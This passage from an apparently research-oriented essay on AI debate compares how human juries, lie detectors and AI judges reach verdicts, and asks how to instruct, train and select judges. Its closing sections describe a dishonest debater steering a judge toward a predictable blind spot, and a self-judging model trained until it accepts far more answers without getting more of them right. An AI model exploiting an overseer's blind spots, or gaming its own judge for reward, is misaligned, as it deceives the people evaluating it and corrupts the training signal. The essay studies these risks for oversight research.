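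The comparison with the best judge is a little unfair to the panel, because Kohli identified that judge from its results on the same items, and the best model varied by task. The panel's shortfall relative to independent voting doesn't have this problem.

Kohli also reports that people's votes were worth those of between 4.0 and 5.8 independent judges. This probably exaggerates how independent people are, because the majority of the 100 people defined the right answer, so any mistake that most of them shared would have counted as correct.

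Voting added even less when small models judged whether solutions to problems were correct and could see the reference answers. In *SLMJURY*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) formed every possible trio from the five best judges, and voting improved accuracy by only 0.06%. The best judges were right nearly 90% of the time on their own, so three judges with independent errors would have reached about 97% by majority vote. They also had trios of models criticise one another's verdicts and revise their own for up to five rounds. This lowered accuracy in every configuration they tried, whether the three were different models or copies of one.

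### Groups that talk before deciding

Talking has worked better for people trying to spot lies. In 2015 Nadav Klein and Nicholas Epley, of the University of Chicago, published four experiments in which people judged recorded speakers alone or in groups. In the first two, according to Quartz's *Research shows how you can tell if someone is lying*, individuals or groups of three judged ten videos of people making a statement. The third used *Golden Balls*, a British game show in which contestants try to tell whether others are lying, sometimes for prizes of about £100,000. The fourth tested the effect of discussion itself, and some groups began by discussing the videos and giving a joint verdict.

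Pacific Standard's *Lie Detection Takes a Village* reports that in the first experiment, groups that talked were right 61.7% of the time and individuals 53.6%. Groups caught 63.9% of the lies, compared with 51.2% for individuals, but were little better at recognising truths.

Discussion made people better at telling lies from truths, not just more suspicious. If half the statements were lies, the overall figures imply that individuals called 44% of the truths false and groups about 40%. On the same assumption, discrimination (d′) rose from 0.18 to 0.60, while response bias changed little, from 0.06 to −0.06.

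Klein and Epley also averaged the judgements of three people who had never spoken to each other. These artificial groups were right 54% of the time, almost the same as individuals. Condorcet's formula explains why, since a majority vote of three independent judges who are each right 53.6% of the time would be right only 55% of the time. A majority vote would need 17 such judges to match the groups that talked. Klein and Epley attribute the advantage to discussion and not to a "wisdom-of-crowds" effect in their summary, reprinted in *Groups are better lie detectors than individuals* (Bownds, 2015). Presumably one person noticed an odd phrase, another noticed a missing detail, and each could explain why it mattered. Averaging their verdicts would have left out those explanations.

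The gain was smaller when more was at stake. ScienceAlert reports a gain of about 8% for white lies and 4% for the game show. In Scientific American's *Lie Detection Is a Team Sport*, Epley cautions that the effects are small and variable. Scientific American's *Groups of People Spot Lies More Often Than Individuals Do* reports that groups of three and six were equally good at spotting lies. In the same article, the psychologist R. Scott Tindale suggests that trial judges should explicitly tell juries to assess witnesses' honesty, so that jurors are more likely to discuss it.

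Other studies have had mixed results. In *Structured Groups Make More Accurate Veracity Judgments Than Individuals*, Hamlin, Bolger and colleagues list two more studies in which groups did better than individuals, although in one of them only groups whose members already worked together did better. They also list two in which groups did no better. One of those tested pairs, and the other was a weak test because it used only two speakers.

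Their own experiment tested the effect of reading other people's reasons without conversation. The 250 participants judged 16 written accounts of holidays, half of them invented. For each account, most participants then saw the verdicts and reasons of one, five, nine or 13 other people, and could change their minds. Accuracy across the whole experiment rose only from 64.6% to 66.6%, and seeing more people's reasons made no significant difference. Some of the gain may have come from answering a second time, because the comparison with people who saw only a summary of the account narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.051).

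Participants seem to have made poor use of what they saw. Hamlin and colleagues had chosen accounts that about 60% of people judge correctly, so most verdicts on each account should have been right. If each of 13 verdicts had an independent 60% chance of being right, the majority would be right 77% of the time. Someone who followed the majority would have done better than the participants, who weighed everybody's reasons for themselves.

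### Majorities in the jury room

When jurors discuss a case, the side with more supporters at the start usually wins. In *The American Jury* (1966), Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel reconstructed the first ballots of 225 criminal juries from interviews with jurors. If seven to eleven of the twelve jurors first voted guilty, the jury convicted 86% of the time. If one to five did, it acquitted 91% of the time. Most minorities therefore neither persuaded the majority nor prevented a verdict by holding out.

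The remaining jurors may have joined the majority to conform, because it had the better arguments, or because the same evidence eventually convinced them. Robert MacCoun and Norbert Kerr found that in mock juries, a faction favouring acquittal was more likely to prevail than an equally large faction favouring conviction, because the standard of reasonable doubt made acquittal easier to argue for. Debate judges have no standard that favours one side, so the number of supporters might matter even more.

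Hamlin and colleagues point out that following the majority can make groups more accurate. If individuals are slightly better than chance, the majority will usually be right, and people who give in to it will usually be correcting a mistake. But this only makes a group as accurate as a majority vote, which would have been about 55% for Klein and Epley's groups of three. The groups reached 61.7%, so their members must sometimes have persuaded a mistaken majority or worked out something that none of them had seen alone.

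*The potential for effective reasoning guides children's preference for small group discussion* summarises research on group problem-solving in which a single correct member can persuade a mistaken majority, an effect called "truth wins". It occurs when the group shares a way of demonstrating that an answer is right or wrong. The strength of the argument, rather than the speaker's confidence, predicts success. Jurors deciding whether a witness is honest seldom have such a demonstration, and neither do people reading a debate on a subject they don't know.

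### Voting after an AI debate

In 2026, Maria Victoria Carro and colleagues tried both methods on debate judges in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They chose ten scientific and technological developments, such as supersonic aircraft and controlled nuclear fusion, and wrote ten pairs of specific claims about each. Each pair had one true claim and one false one. One true claim was that the United States held back an existing market by banning supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s. The false claim paired with it was that the government supported exploratory research and then gave up because such flights weren't viable.

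Judges first said whether they thought the technology existed, and the researchers kept the numbers of right and wrong answers roughly equal. Judges then chose between two specific claims and rated their confidence. Next, they either read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, with three turns of up to 100 words per side, or questioned a single consultant, and then they chose again. Some judges then discussed the debate for three to ten minutes in a group of two to four people, and others discussed it with two AI models.

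Carro and colleagues kept 507 judgements from people, each of whom saw only one debate or consultancy. The researchers afterwards sorted judges who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three and counted their verdicts, so no judge took part in a vote.

| Procedure | Before | After the debate or consultancy | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% | – |
| Debate, one judge | 41.3% | 57.6% | – |
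| Debate, then a question about a related claim | 50.6% | 58.4% | – |
| Debate, then discussion with people | 52.0% | 63.0% | 62.2% |
| Debate, then discussion with two AI models | 50.5% | 54.3% | 57.1% |
| Debate, majority vote of three | 43.1% | 62.5% | – |
| Debate, vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% | – |

The improvement was statistically significant for single judges who read a debate and for both kinds of voting (p = 0.028 in each case). About 21% of the single judges switched from the wrong claim to the right one after a debate, and only 4% switched the other way. After a consultancy the figures were 20% and 23%, so the consultant changed many judges' minds without making the judges more accurate. Consultancy also raised their average confidence from 57 to 73 out of 100.

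The groups gained 19 points, compared with 16 for single judges, and almost all of the groups' gain came from reading the debate rather than from voting. Carro and colleagues pooled individual judges from the debate and deliberation experiments, and these judges were right 61.3% of the time after the debate. The majority vote was right 62.5% of the time, about one point more. A majority vote of three independent judges, each right 61.3% of the time, would have been right 67% of the time.

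Weighting by confidence did slightly better, at 65.3% versus 62.5%, but that is a difference of two groups out of 72, and the difference was also two groups before the debate. Weighting can rarely change much in a panel of three, because a lone dissenter wins only by being more confident than the other two judges combined.

Confidence predicted accuracy better here than in lie-detection experiments, where it is nearly useless. Judges whose confidence after the debate was at least 75 out of 100 were right 74% of the time. This supports the UK AI Security Institute's idea of weighting judges by confidence, provided they rate it before discussing the debate with others. Discussion raised average confidence from 66 to 71 but left accuracy unchanged, so ratings taken afterward would give extra weight to verdicts that hadn't improved.

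### How far to trust the human results

The single judges in the debate condition began below chance, at 41.3%, and had more room to improve than those who questioned a consultant. Despite their gain, they ended up right in only 53 of 92 cases, and someone tossing a coin would do at least that well about 9% of the time. The final nine-point gap between debate and consultancy could easily be due to chance with groups of this size.

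There is also no firm evidence that a debate helps with related claims. Judges who read about one claim and then answered a question about another were right 58.4% of the time (95% confidence interval: 49% to 67%). Carro and colleagues interpret this as a benefit that carries over, but the interval includes 50%.

Carro and colleagues wrote the claims themselves and didn't have experts check them, and some of the "true" statements are debatable. One says that 3D printing has enabled people to make human organs artificially, but a biologist might reasonably object that printing tissue or a simple structure isn't the same as making a working organ. A judge who chose the supposedly false side of such a question may have had good reason to.

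The questions also required specialised facts but no long chains of reasoning, so the results don't show whether several judges would cope better with an argument that one judge can't follow. And because the debaters argued for fixed claims, the experiments didn't test the danger in Voudouris's debate-by-jury proposal, which is that debaters could search for claims that most judges would get wrong.

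### AI judges with assigned beliefs

Carro and colleagues also collected more than 75,000 verdicts from AI judges. When the researchers didn't try to influence the models' beliefs, most already knew many of the answers, and reading a debate had mixed effects:

| Judge | Before the debate | After the debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
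| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only GPT-5.2's gain and the large loss for Gemma, a small open model, were statistically significant. Newer models have since replaced these judges, but the spread in results is a reason to test a judge before relying on it.

For the panels, the researchers told each model to hold either the right or the wrong general view of the technology. Panels of three were split two to one, and panels of seven four to three. In half the panels, the majority started with the wrong view. With identical judges, voting left accuracy close to 50%, and panels of seven did no better than panels of three. The design nearly guaranteed this, because the researchers had chosen which side had the majority. The result shows what happens when most of a panel shares a mistake, but not how often this happens in real panels.

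In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges in the minority after the debate changed their answers 25% of the time during discussion, compared with 8% for those in the majority. When the panel had to reach a consensus, 54% of minority judges changed their answers. Requiring consensus reduced accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%, mostly because panels that started with a correct majority ended up with the wrong answer more often.

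Minority judges were no more likely to hold out when they were right. In these three-judge panels, they abandoned a correct answer 25.8% of the time and a wrong one 17.7% of the time. In panels of seven, the figures were 16.5% and 8.6%. The correct minorities had also been more confident beforehand. For panels of three, however, the difference in switching rates was not statistically significant after controlling for confidence (p = 0.22).

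The pattern reversed in panels that mixed different models and gave each judge a different demographic profile. In mixed panels of seven, only 11.1% of the correct minority judges switched to the majority's answer, compared with 27.8% of the incorrect ones, and discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. This suggests that varied judges can learn from one another, while copies of one model mostly conform. But Carro and colleagues varied the models and the profiles together, so they can't tell which of the two helped.

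Assigning beliefs to the judges also makes their errors harder to interpret. The judges had instructions to answer from a particular point of view but to revise it if the debate gave them strong enough reasons. A model that kept its wrong answer might have been following the first instruction rather than weighing the arguments badly. This explanation doesn't apply to jurors, because nobody assigns them their mistaken beliefs.

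### Why talking helped in one case and not the other

Klein and Epley's groups gained from discussion but not from averaging their verdicts, whereas Carro and colleagues report their best human results for voting and no gain from discussion. The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because voting added less than half a point in Klein and Epley's first experiment and only about one point over individual judges in Carro and colleagues' study. The larger difference, still to be explained, is that discussion added eight points in Klein and Epley's study and nothing in Carro and colleagues'.

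Chance alone is probably not the explanation. Of the 127 people who discussed a debate with others, seven switched from the right claim to the wrong one and six switched from wrong to right. With so few switches, split almost evenly, the true gain in accuracy from discussion could be perhaps five percentage points, but is unlikely to be eight.

The need for agreement doesn't explain the difference either. Klein and Epley's groups gave a joint verdict, while Carro and colleagues recorded each person's final choice. But ScienceAlert describes an unpublished follow-up in which Klein found that discussion helped even when groups didn't have to agree.

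Another possibility is that people defend an answer once they have committed to it. Carro and colleagues' judges had chosen a claim twice before they talked, and Hamlin and colleagues' participants, who also answered first, gained very little from other people's reasons. But an early answer evidently doesn't stop people from learning from a conversation. In an experiment reported in *Thinking together*, people judged whether news was fake and then argued about it briefly in small groups. Their judgements were more accurate after the discussion than before it, and more accurate than when people had extra time to think alone.

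The most plausible explanation is that the people who watched videos had more to tell each other than Carro and colleagues' judges did. A video of someone speaking contains far more detail than one viewer will notice, so three viewers can point out different things. Carro and colleagues' judges had all read the same debate of at most 600 words. Two capable debaters had already picked out the main points on both sides and answered each other, which is much of what a group discussion would otherwise do. The judges weren't experts and were told not to look anything up, so they had few new facts to offer.

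The same explanation fits the mock trial about the rat studies, in which deliberation improved verdicts. Jurors had listened to long technical testimony and could point out flaws that others had missed. Discussing fake news may help for a similar reason, because one person may know something about the story that the others don't. None of these comparisons isolates the cause, though, since the experiments also differed in participants, materials and time limits.

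If the explanation is right, discussion should help debate judges most when debates are long or when one judge can show the others something decisive, such as a contradiction between two quotations. It should help least in short debates on unfamiliar subjects, where judges have little to share but their opinions. A private vote is safer there because nobody gives up a right answer just to join the majority. Designers can also have judges vote privately before any discussion, which takes almost no effort and lets designers see whether the discussion corrects mistakes or spreads them.

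## Instructing, training and choosing judges

Besides improving the procedure, courts and debate designers can try to improve the judging by warning judges, training them or choosing different ones. These measures are worth taking if they make judges better at telling good evidence from bad (a sensitivity effect), and not just more likely to reject evidence of every kind (a scepticism effect).

Suppose researchers test a warning about eyewitnesses in a single mock trial with a weak identification, and convictions fall. Jurors may have noticed the weakness, or they may now distrust every eyewitness. Researchers can't tell which happened unless they vary the quality of the evidence. Penrod and Cutler reviewed six early experiments on expert testimony about memory. Jurors who heard an expert convicted less often, but four of the experiments did not independently vary the expert testimony and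 the conditions that make an identification reliable.

### Teaching jurors about eyewitnesses

Cutler, Penrod and Dexter ran an experiment without that flaw. They showed 538 students versions of the liquor-store robbery trial. In the weak version, the robber wore a disguise and displayed a gun, and the clerk identified him two weeks later, after the police gave suggestive instructions. The strong version reversed each of these conditions. Some participants also heard a psychologist explain how such conditions affect memory.

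Without the psychologist, the conditions made little difference to verdicts (d = 0.20, where d is the gap between two groups in standard deviations). When the psychologist explained the research without statistics, d rose to 0.94. The overall conviction rate barely changed, so the testimony made jurors more sensitive to the conditions without making them more sceptical. But when the psychologist also quoted percentages from experiments, d fell to 0.08. This drop is hard to explain, and each version of the testimony had only about 100 participants. The testimony without statistics also made jurors overcorrect for confidence, by convicting less often when the clerk was more certain.

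Without expert testimony, jurors still said when asked that a disguise makes identification harder, but they gave the disguise almost no weight in their verdicts. Penrod and Cutler distinguish knowing that a factor matters from using it in a decision.

Later research on expert testimony has been less consistent. Rakoff, a federal trial judge, writes that some studies find it helps jurors discriminate better, while others find it only makes them more sceptical in general. In Penrod and Cutler's own later work, a court-appointed expert only made jurors more sceptical.

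An instruction from the trial judge costs less than expert testimony. Since the 1970s, judges in many American courts have used the Telfaire instruction to remind jurors to consider factors such as whether the witness had a good opportunity to see the offender. In New Jersey's much more detailed Henderson instructions, introduced in 2012, the trial judge explains that memory doesn't work like a video recording and describes how stress, distance, lighting and police procedure can affect an identification.

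In *The Novel New Jersey Eyewitness Instruction Induces Skepticism but Not Sensitivity*, Papailiou, Yokum and Robertson (2015) showed 335 people a filmed murder trial. In the weak version, the officer running the lineup knew who the suspect was, used only five photographs and told the witness afterwards that she had chosen correctly. In the strong version, none of this was true. The trial judge read out either the New Jersey instruction or a much shorter one modelled on Florida's.

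The table compares their results with two experiments they describe and one by the legal psychologist Rebecca Helm. Here d′ counts a conviction on strong evidence as a hit and one on weak evidence as a false alarm.

| What jurors received | Convictions, weak evidence | Convictions, strong evidence | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telfaire instruction | 3% → 3% | 41% → 7% | 1.7 → 0.4 |
| New Jersey instruction | 23% → 9% | 26% → 12% | 0.1 → 0.2 |
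| 24-slide lesson on eyewitnesses | about 30% → 16% | about 30% → 55% | 0 → 1.1 |
| Helm's training direction | 41% → 24% | 72% → 73% | 0.8 → 1.3 |

The New Jersey instruction cut convictions by 14 percentage points whether the identification was weak or strong. Papailiou and colleagues suggest that jurors may take such a long warning as a hint that this particular witness is unreliable. Length alone might also explain the effect, since this instruction took about 15 minutes to read out and the other instruction took 5.

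Other tests of the Henderson instructions have also been discouraging. In *Henderson Instructions* (2017), the instructions made 468 adults more sceptical of the identification in general. In *Eyewitnesses in the courtroom*, they had no effect on the verdicts that 79 mock juries reached after deliberating. Those juries convicted more often when the police had followed better procedures, whether or not they received the instructions. However, a revised version made jurors more sensitive to the conditions in which the witness saw the crime, according to *Improving the effectiveness of the Henderson instruction safeguard against unreliable eyewitness identification*.

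Papailiou and colleagues propose that trial judges skip the warning about lineups when the police have followed good procedures. If jurors then convicted at the rates in the table, 9% would convict on weak evidence and 26% on strong, and d′ would rise to 0.7. This increase would come from the trial judge evaluating the lineup for the jurors, who would be no better at doing so. Debate software could do something similar by warning the judge only about quotations it couldn't verify.

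### Explaining instead of warning

The last two rows of the table are more encouraging. Helm (2021), in *Evaluating witness testimony*, argues that brief warnings fail because they give jurors conclusions without reasons and don't help them recognise when a warning applies. Her training direction describes the research and gives examples of how false memories form. The trial judge delivers it before jurors hear any evidence.

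Helm tested it on 411 British adults with a written case based on that of Sam Hallam, whose murder conviction an appeal court quashed in 2012. In the weak version, one witness named the defendant only after seeing him in the street the next day, and the other did so only after hearing his name from her. All eight memory experts who read this version thought the defendant should be found not guilty.

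The direction reduced convictions on weak evidence and left them almost unchanged on strong evidence, whereas a brief warning had no significant effect on verdicts. To show a sensitivity effect, Helm needed evidence that the direction's effects in weak and strong cases differed, but that test narrowly missed significance (p = 0.096), so the result is promising but not yet secure.

Helm argues that the direction should come early because jurors start building a story of the case as soon as they hear evidence. A more recent experiment, reported in *The Timing of Expert Testimony on Juror Assessments of Eyewitness Reliability* (2026), casts some doubt on this. Its 431 participants became more sensitive to lineup fairness when they heard an expert, but hearing the expert before the eyewitness only made them more sceptical.

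All these experiments measure whether jurors respond to the features that researchers consider important. Helm and Chen (2025), in *Social Metamemory Judgments in the Legal Context*, instead checked people's judgments against known correct answers. Witnesses watched a staged laptop theft and about five minutes later tried to pick out the thief from a lineup. Other people then judged whether each identification was correct. Some first read a warning that confident witnesses can be wrong, and others received Wixted and Wells's estimates of how accurate witnesses are at each level of confidence. Helm and Chen found no evidence that either instruction helped.

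Helm and Chen point out that the instructions that have increased sensitivity elsewhere all trained jurors rather than just warning them. Very specific advice may also work. *Keep it simple* reports three experiments in which short instructions helped people discount confidence that a witness first expressed in court, and simple directions from an expert helped even more. The equivalent for debate judges would be a rule such as "check whether the quotation answers the objection", which is easier to apply than a reminder that debaters may mislead.

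### Training people to spot lies

In 2016 Hauch, Sporer and colleagues pooled 30 studies that compared trained and untrained lie detectors. Training improved accuracy by a modest 0.33 standard deviations, so the average trained person did better than about 63% of untrained people. In the 11 studies that reported lies and truths separately, training improved accuracy on lies by 0.42 standard deviations and left accuracy on truths almost unchanged (0.06), so it slightly improved people's ability to tell the two apart.

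Training worked best when it taught people to focus on what speakers said. Lessons about body language or tone of voice did little, and so did simply telling people whether their answers were right. Debate judges mostly read text, so they could use the kind of training that worked best.

Verschuere and colleagues (2023) tried a simpler method than a course, telling participants to ignore everything except how detailed a statement was. Across nine experiments, accuracy with this instruction ranged from 59% to 79%, while people who judged honesty by intuition did no better than chance. For an unbiased judge, that range corresponds to a d′ of 0.5 to 1.6, compared with about 0.2 in ordinary lie detection.

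This seems to conflict with Hartwig and Bond's estimate that choosing cues perfectly would barely help, probably because detail distinguished lies from truths unusually well in these statements. If so, the rule will work less well on other kinds of lie. It may not work on honest mistakes at all. In Helm and Chen's experiment, people who relied on what the witness said were more accurate than those who drew inferences from things like the amount of detail.

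The same rule would be a poor choice for AI debates, because a model can write a detailed argument for either answer. Relying on one good cue could still be useful if designers found one that a dishonest debater can't easily fake. An unanswered objection backed by a verified quotation is a plausible candidate, but nobody seems to have tested it as a rule for judges.

### Are professional judges better?

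Trial judges do no better than other people in lie-detection experiments, even though they have far more practice than jurors. In Kovera's research, they were as likely to admit a flawed study as a sound one.

Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich (2007) gave Florida trial judges three short puzzles with tempting wrong answers to test how well they resist intuitive errors. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but many people answer 10. The judges averaged 1.23 right answers out of three, and nearly a third got none right. The puzzles are very different from a trial, but the results suggest that legal experience doesn't stop people from trusting their first impression.

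People sometimes defend juries by pointing out how often juries agree with trial judges. Kalven and Zeisel asked trial judges how they would have decided 3,576 criminal cases, and the judges agreed with the jury in about 78% of them. In most of the other cases, the judge would have convicted a defendant the jury acquitted.

Agreement says surprisingly little about accuracy. If trial judges and juries were equally accurate and made their mistakes independently, the rate of agreement would be

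A = p² + (1 − p)²

where p is the chance that each is right. An agreement rate of 78% then gives a p of about 87%. But if they shared many mistakes, they could both be right in 58% of cases and both wrong in 20%, which also adds up to 78%. Juries would then be right at most 80% of the time. The agreement rate can't distinguish these possibilities.

Debate has the same problem when developers train an AI judge to predict human verdicts. A high agreement rate shows that the AI judge imitates people well, including when they are wrong.

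### Judges who already know the AI's answer

Trial judges often tell jurors to disregard inadmissible evidence. Steblay, Hosch and colleagues (2006) pooled 48 studies of these instructions, with 8,474 participants. The evidence still influenced verdicts despite the instruction, although jurors complied better when the trial judge explained why they should ignore it.

Someone overseeing an AI system may also have trouble ignoring what they have already seen. Debate experiments usually hide which answer the model prefers, but in practice a person checking a model's answer has generally read it and knows that the model is usually right.

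Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, ran two experiments on people in that position. Participants answered difficult two-choice questions about law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. They knew that the AI was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". It was right on 75% of the questions.

In the first experiment, 192 people each answered four questions after questioning a chatbot. Half of them had first read AI-written arguments for both answers, much like a one-round debate. Those who read the arguments were right 73% of the time, compared with 69% for the others. Neither group was more accurate than the chatbot. Participants answered correctly in only 72 of the 192 cases in which the chatbot's original answer was wrong. In 20 of those cases, the chatbot had supported the right answer during the conversation.

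People who had read both arguments moved less towards the chatbot's answer. This could be a scepticism effect, and Recchia and colleagues found no significant evidence that the arguments changed how well people's movement towards an answer matched whether it was right. However, an unplanned analysis found that when the chatbot was wrong, people who had read both arguments were more accurate than those who hadn't, with no matching loss of accuracy when it was right. This is tentative evidence that even a very short debate can help people catch a mostly reliable system's mistakes.

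The second experiment gave 106 paid freelancers much more time. Each answered 48 questions over several weeks, in three steps:

1. They estimated the probability that each answer was right.
2. They read GPT-4's answer and revised their estimate.
3. They researched the question online for about 20 minutes, without using AI, and gave a final estimate.

Half of them also received six AI-written questions to research, meant to help them find mistakes in GPT-4's answer. This half was right 73% of the time and the other half 74%. Ten more people, who did their own research without seeing GPT-4's answer, were also right 73% of the time.

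Researching GPT-4's answers made both groups more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong. If people had weighed the evidence correctly, their confidence in the wrong answers should have fallen on average. *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026), a shorter version of the paper, quotes a participant who concluded that a wrong answer must be right after finding "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI".

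Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes. But for the questions that misled GPT-4, the easiest evidence to find online may also be misleading. Researchers could separate the two explanations by having some people finish their research before they see the AI's answer.

The suggested research questions did slightly more harm than good. People who received them moved towards GPT-4's wrong answers as much as everyone else but less towards its right ones. Ordinary scepticism would also have reduced the number of wrong answers they accepted. Subject experts thought only about 40% of the questions were likely to help. The disadvantage appeared only among the first 67 participants. Later participants received different instructions and $15 for each correct answer.

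Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed a 2022 experiment in which people working with a chatbot did better than either people or the chatbot alone. On factual questions, participants did best when they talked to the chatbot least. They may have answered the questions they knew and trusted the chatbot on the rest. This strategy works while people know things the model doesn't, but it gives less protection as models improve.

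### What a warning does to a training signal

In training, a judge's verdicts become rewards, so a warning to the judge can affect what the model learns. Suppose that a single model answers questions and earns a reward of 1 when the judge accepts its answer and 0 otherwise. All the rates here are invented:

| Judge | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Average extra reward for being right | Verdicts needed |
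|---|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | 90% | 50% | 0.40 | 1 |
| Warning cuts both by 20 points | 70% | 30% | 0.40 | 1.2 |
| Warning cuts both by 40% | 54% | 30% | 0.24 | 3.7 |
| Useful training | 90% | 30% | 0.60 | 0.4 |

The last column shows roughly how many verdicts it takes to measure the extra reward with the same relative precision, compared with no warning. It assumes equal numbers of right and wrong answers.

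Only the useful training strengthens the model's incentive to be right. With the warning that cuts both rates by 20 points, the judge accepts far fewer wrong answers, but the incentive is unchanged because the model still gains 0.40 on average by being right. The verdicts are also slightly noisier. If the warning cuts both rates by the same proportion, the incentive falls to 0.24, and the developers need almost four times as many verdicts.

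General suspicion can still change the model's behaviour if the model is allowed to decline a question. Suppose it gets a reward of 0.6 for saying it doesn't know. With no warning, answering has the higher expected reward whenever the model has more than a 25% chance of being right, because 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.6. After the 20-point warning, it needs more than a 75% chance. A developer who wants a more cautious model could get one more directly by changing the reward for declining.

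In a debate between two assigned answers, warning the judge about deception changes the rewards only if it makes the judge more suspicious of one debater than the other, because equal suspicion of both cancels out.

### Testing and selecting debate judges

A court rarely learns whether its verdicts were right, so it can't tell jurors how well they did or choose the accurate ones next time. The people running an AI debate programme can mix questions with known answers into a judge's work without revealing which they are. They can then score the judge, explain mistakes, and drop judges who do badly or give their verdicts less weight.

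Michael, Khan, Rahman, Carro and their colleagues all scored judges against known answers, but they didn't compare judges who received feedback with judges who didn't. Feedback has done little to improve people's ability to detect lies, perhaps because they learn that a speaker lied but not what gave the lie away. A debate programme could show the judge the quotation or objection that should have decided the case. *A Data Blueprint for Adjudicating AI Debate*, a proposal by Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues that has no results yet, recommends recording every verdict together with the judge's reasons, the full exchange and the evidence. Researchers could use those records to find which kinds of reasoning tend to lead to wrong verdicts.

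A little evidence bears on how to choose judges. Screening workers for resistance to tempting answers improved group performance on logic problems, though the workers weren't judging debates. In Recchia and colleagues' first experiment, people who scored higher on tests of numeracy (a correlation of 0.25) or syllogisms (0.15) were slightly more accurate. A test of resisting intuitive answers, similar to the one the Florida trial judges took, didn't predict accuracy. None of these tests is good enough to use alone for choosing judges.

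Scores on the actual task should be more useful, but luck affects them too. If everyone had a 73% chance of answering each of 48 questions correctly, scores would still have a standard deviation of about 6 percentage points. Among the freelancers who saw GPT-4's answers, the standard deviation was only 4 to 6 points, so there is no sign that some were more skilled than others. Among the ten people who worked without AI, it was 12 points. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 freelancers, while two others scored 50% and 58%. Ten people are too few to be sure, but relying on the same AI may hide real differences in ability.

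Selecting judges by overall accuracy could favour people who miss errors. Someone who accepted every answer from GPT-4 would have scored 75%, slightly above the average participant, without catching any mistakes. To find judges who notice errors, a programme should score them separately on right and wrong answers, or calculate d′. The problem is smaller in debates with assigned answers, because a judge who always favours the same side is right only half the time if the designers randomise the positions.

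Programmes could also keep all their judges and weight their verdicts. UK AISI distinguishes between giving less weight to a judge's less confident verdicts and giving less weight to judges whose confidence is a poor guide to their accuracy. Carro and colleagues tried weighting votes by confidence, but the gain was too small to be reliable. Weighting judges by their past record is still an open question for human debate judges. UK AISI also wants to know whether judges can learn how long to spend on each question. In theory, they should decide quickly when a question is very easy or so hard that more thought won't help.

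Recchia and colleagues tried two ways of copying the best judges, and both failed. First, they had a chatbot imitate each participant's way of questioning it on 72 new questions. No participant's strategy raised its accuracy by their target of 10 points. The best strategy raised it from 75% to 84.9%, but the conversations were unusually long, and the gain may have come just from giving the chatbot more room to reason. They also trained GPT-4o on 72 records of how the two best unassisted researchers had worked, but it did no better than when they simply asked it the questions.

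Judges selected for their accuracy on questions with known answers may do less well on the questions debate is meant for, which may be harder or invite different mistakes. Designers could partly check this by selecting judges on easy questions and testing them on harder ones whose answers only specialists know. If the selected judges kept their advantage on the harder questions, designers would have more reason to trust them on questions without known answers.

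## What changes when debaters are trained on the judge's verdicts

Unlike a witness, who usually testifies once and risks a perjury charge, an AI debater in training goes through thousands of debates and faces no penalty for a lie that the judge believes. Jury experiments measure how often people go wrong on average, usually with a case that researchers wrote or with volunteers they recorded. Training searches for the arguments on which the judge does worst. Suppose that 1% of the arguments a debater could make for a wrong answer would fool the judge. A debater that chose one at random would succeed 1% of the time, but one that tried 100 independent arguments would find at least one that worked with probability

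1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

| Share of arguments that fool the judge | 100 tries | 1,000 tries | 10,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.01% | 1% | 10% | 63% |

Making a judge ten times harder to fool only makes the search ten times longer. Ordinary testing can miss weaknesses this rare. Even if none of 300 randomly chosen arguments fooled a judge, the true rate could be as high as 1%. In a typical lie-detection experiment, each judge hears only 16 speakers. Real arguments resemble one another, so a search might take longer than the table suggests. But training builds on arguments that partly worked instead of searching blindly, which could make the search much faster.

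### Blind spots and random mistakes

A judge's mistakes are useful to a debater only if they are predictable. Irving and colleagues' prime-counting debate shows why. Suppose the range is 1 to 100, which contains 25 primes, and the judge wrongly believes that 91 is prime. A dishonest debater can then win by claiming that there are 26:

1. It gives the correct count for 1 to 50, which is 15, and says 11 instead of 10 for 51 to 100.
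2. The opponent disputes the false count. The dishonest debater halves that range, and again puts the extra prime in the half that contains 91.
3. After a few more rounds, the only remaining dispute is whether 91 is prime. The judge says yes.

This judge is right about 99 of the 100 numbers but gets every such debate wrong. A judge who made random mistakes about 1% of the time would get only about 1% of the debates wrong, because the debater couldn't predict the mistakes and steer the debate toward them. Both judges would score 99% on a test that covered every number.

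Voudouris warns about this kind of steering. He regards supervising capable AI as a hard version of the principal-agent problem, in which one party depends on another whose interests differ and whose work it can't fully monitor. His partial remedy, debate-by-jury, wouldn't help in the example if most jurors also thought 91 was prime.

If the rules allowed one more step, an honest opponent could still help by pointing out that 7 × 13 = 91, which the judge can check. A blind spot is therefore most dangerous when nobody can explain the mistake in terms the judge will accept. Optimists and pessimists about debate disagree mainly about how often that will happen.

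### Training with no opponent

Judge hacking is easy to produce without an opponent. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had a small language model answer school mathematics problems and judge its own answers without seeing the correct ones, then trained it to favour the kinds of answer it had accepted. After two rounds, the share of its answers that the model accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct stayed at about 20%.

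Zhou had deliberately kept accuracy low by having the model answer with little reasoning. When the model could reason step by step, it answered most problems correctly, which left fewer wrong answers to pass off as right, and the gap between acceptance and accuracy was only about nine percentage points.

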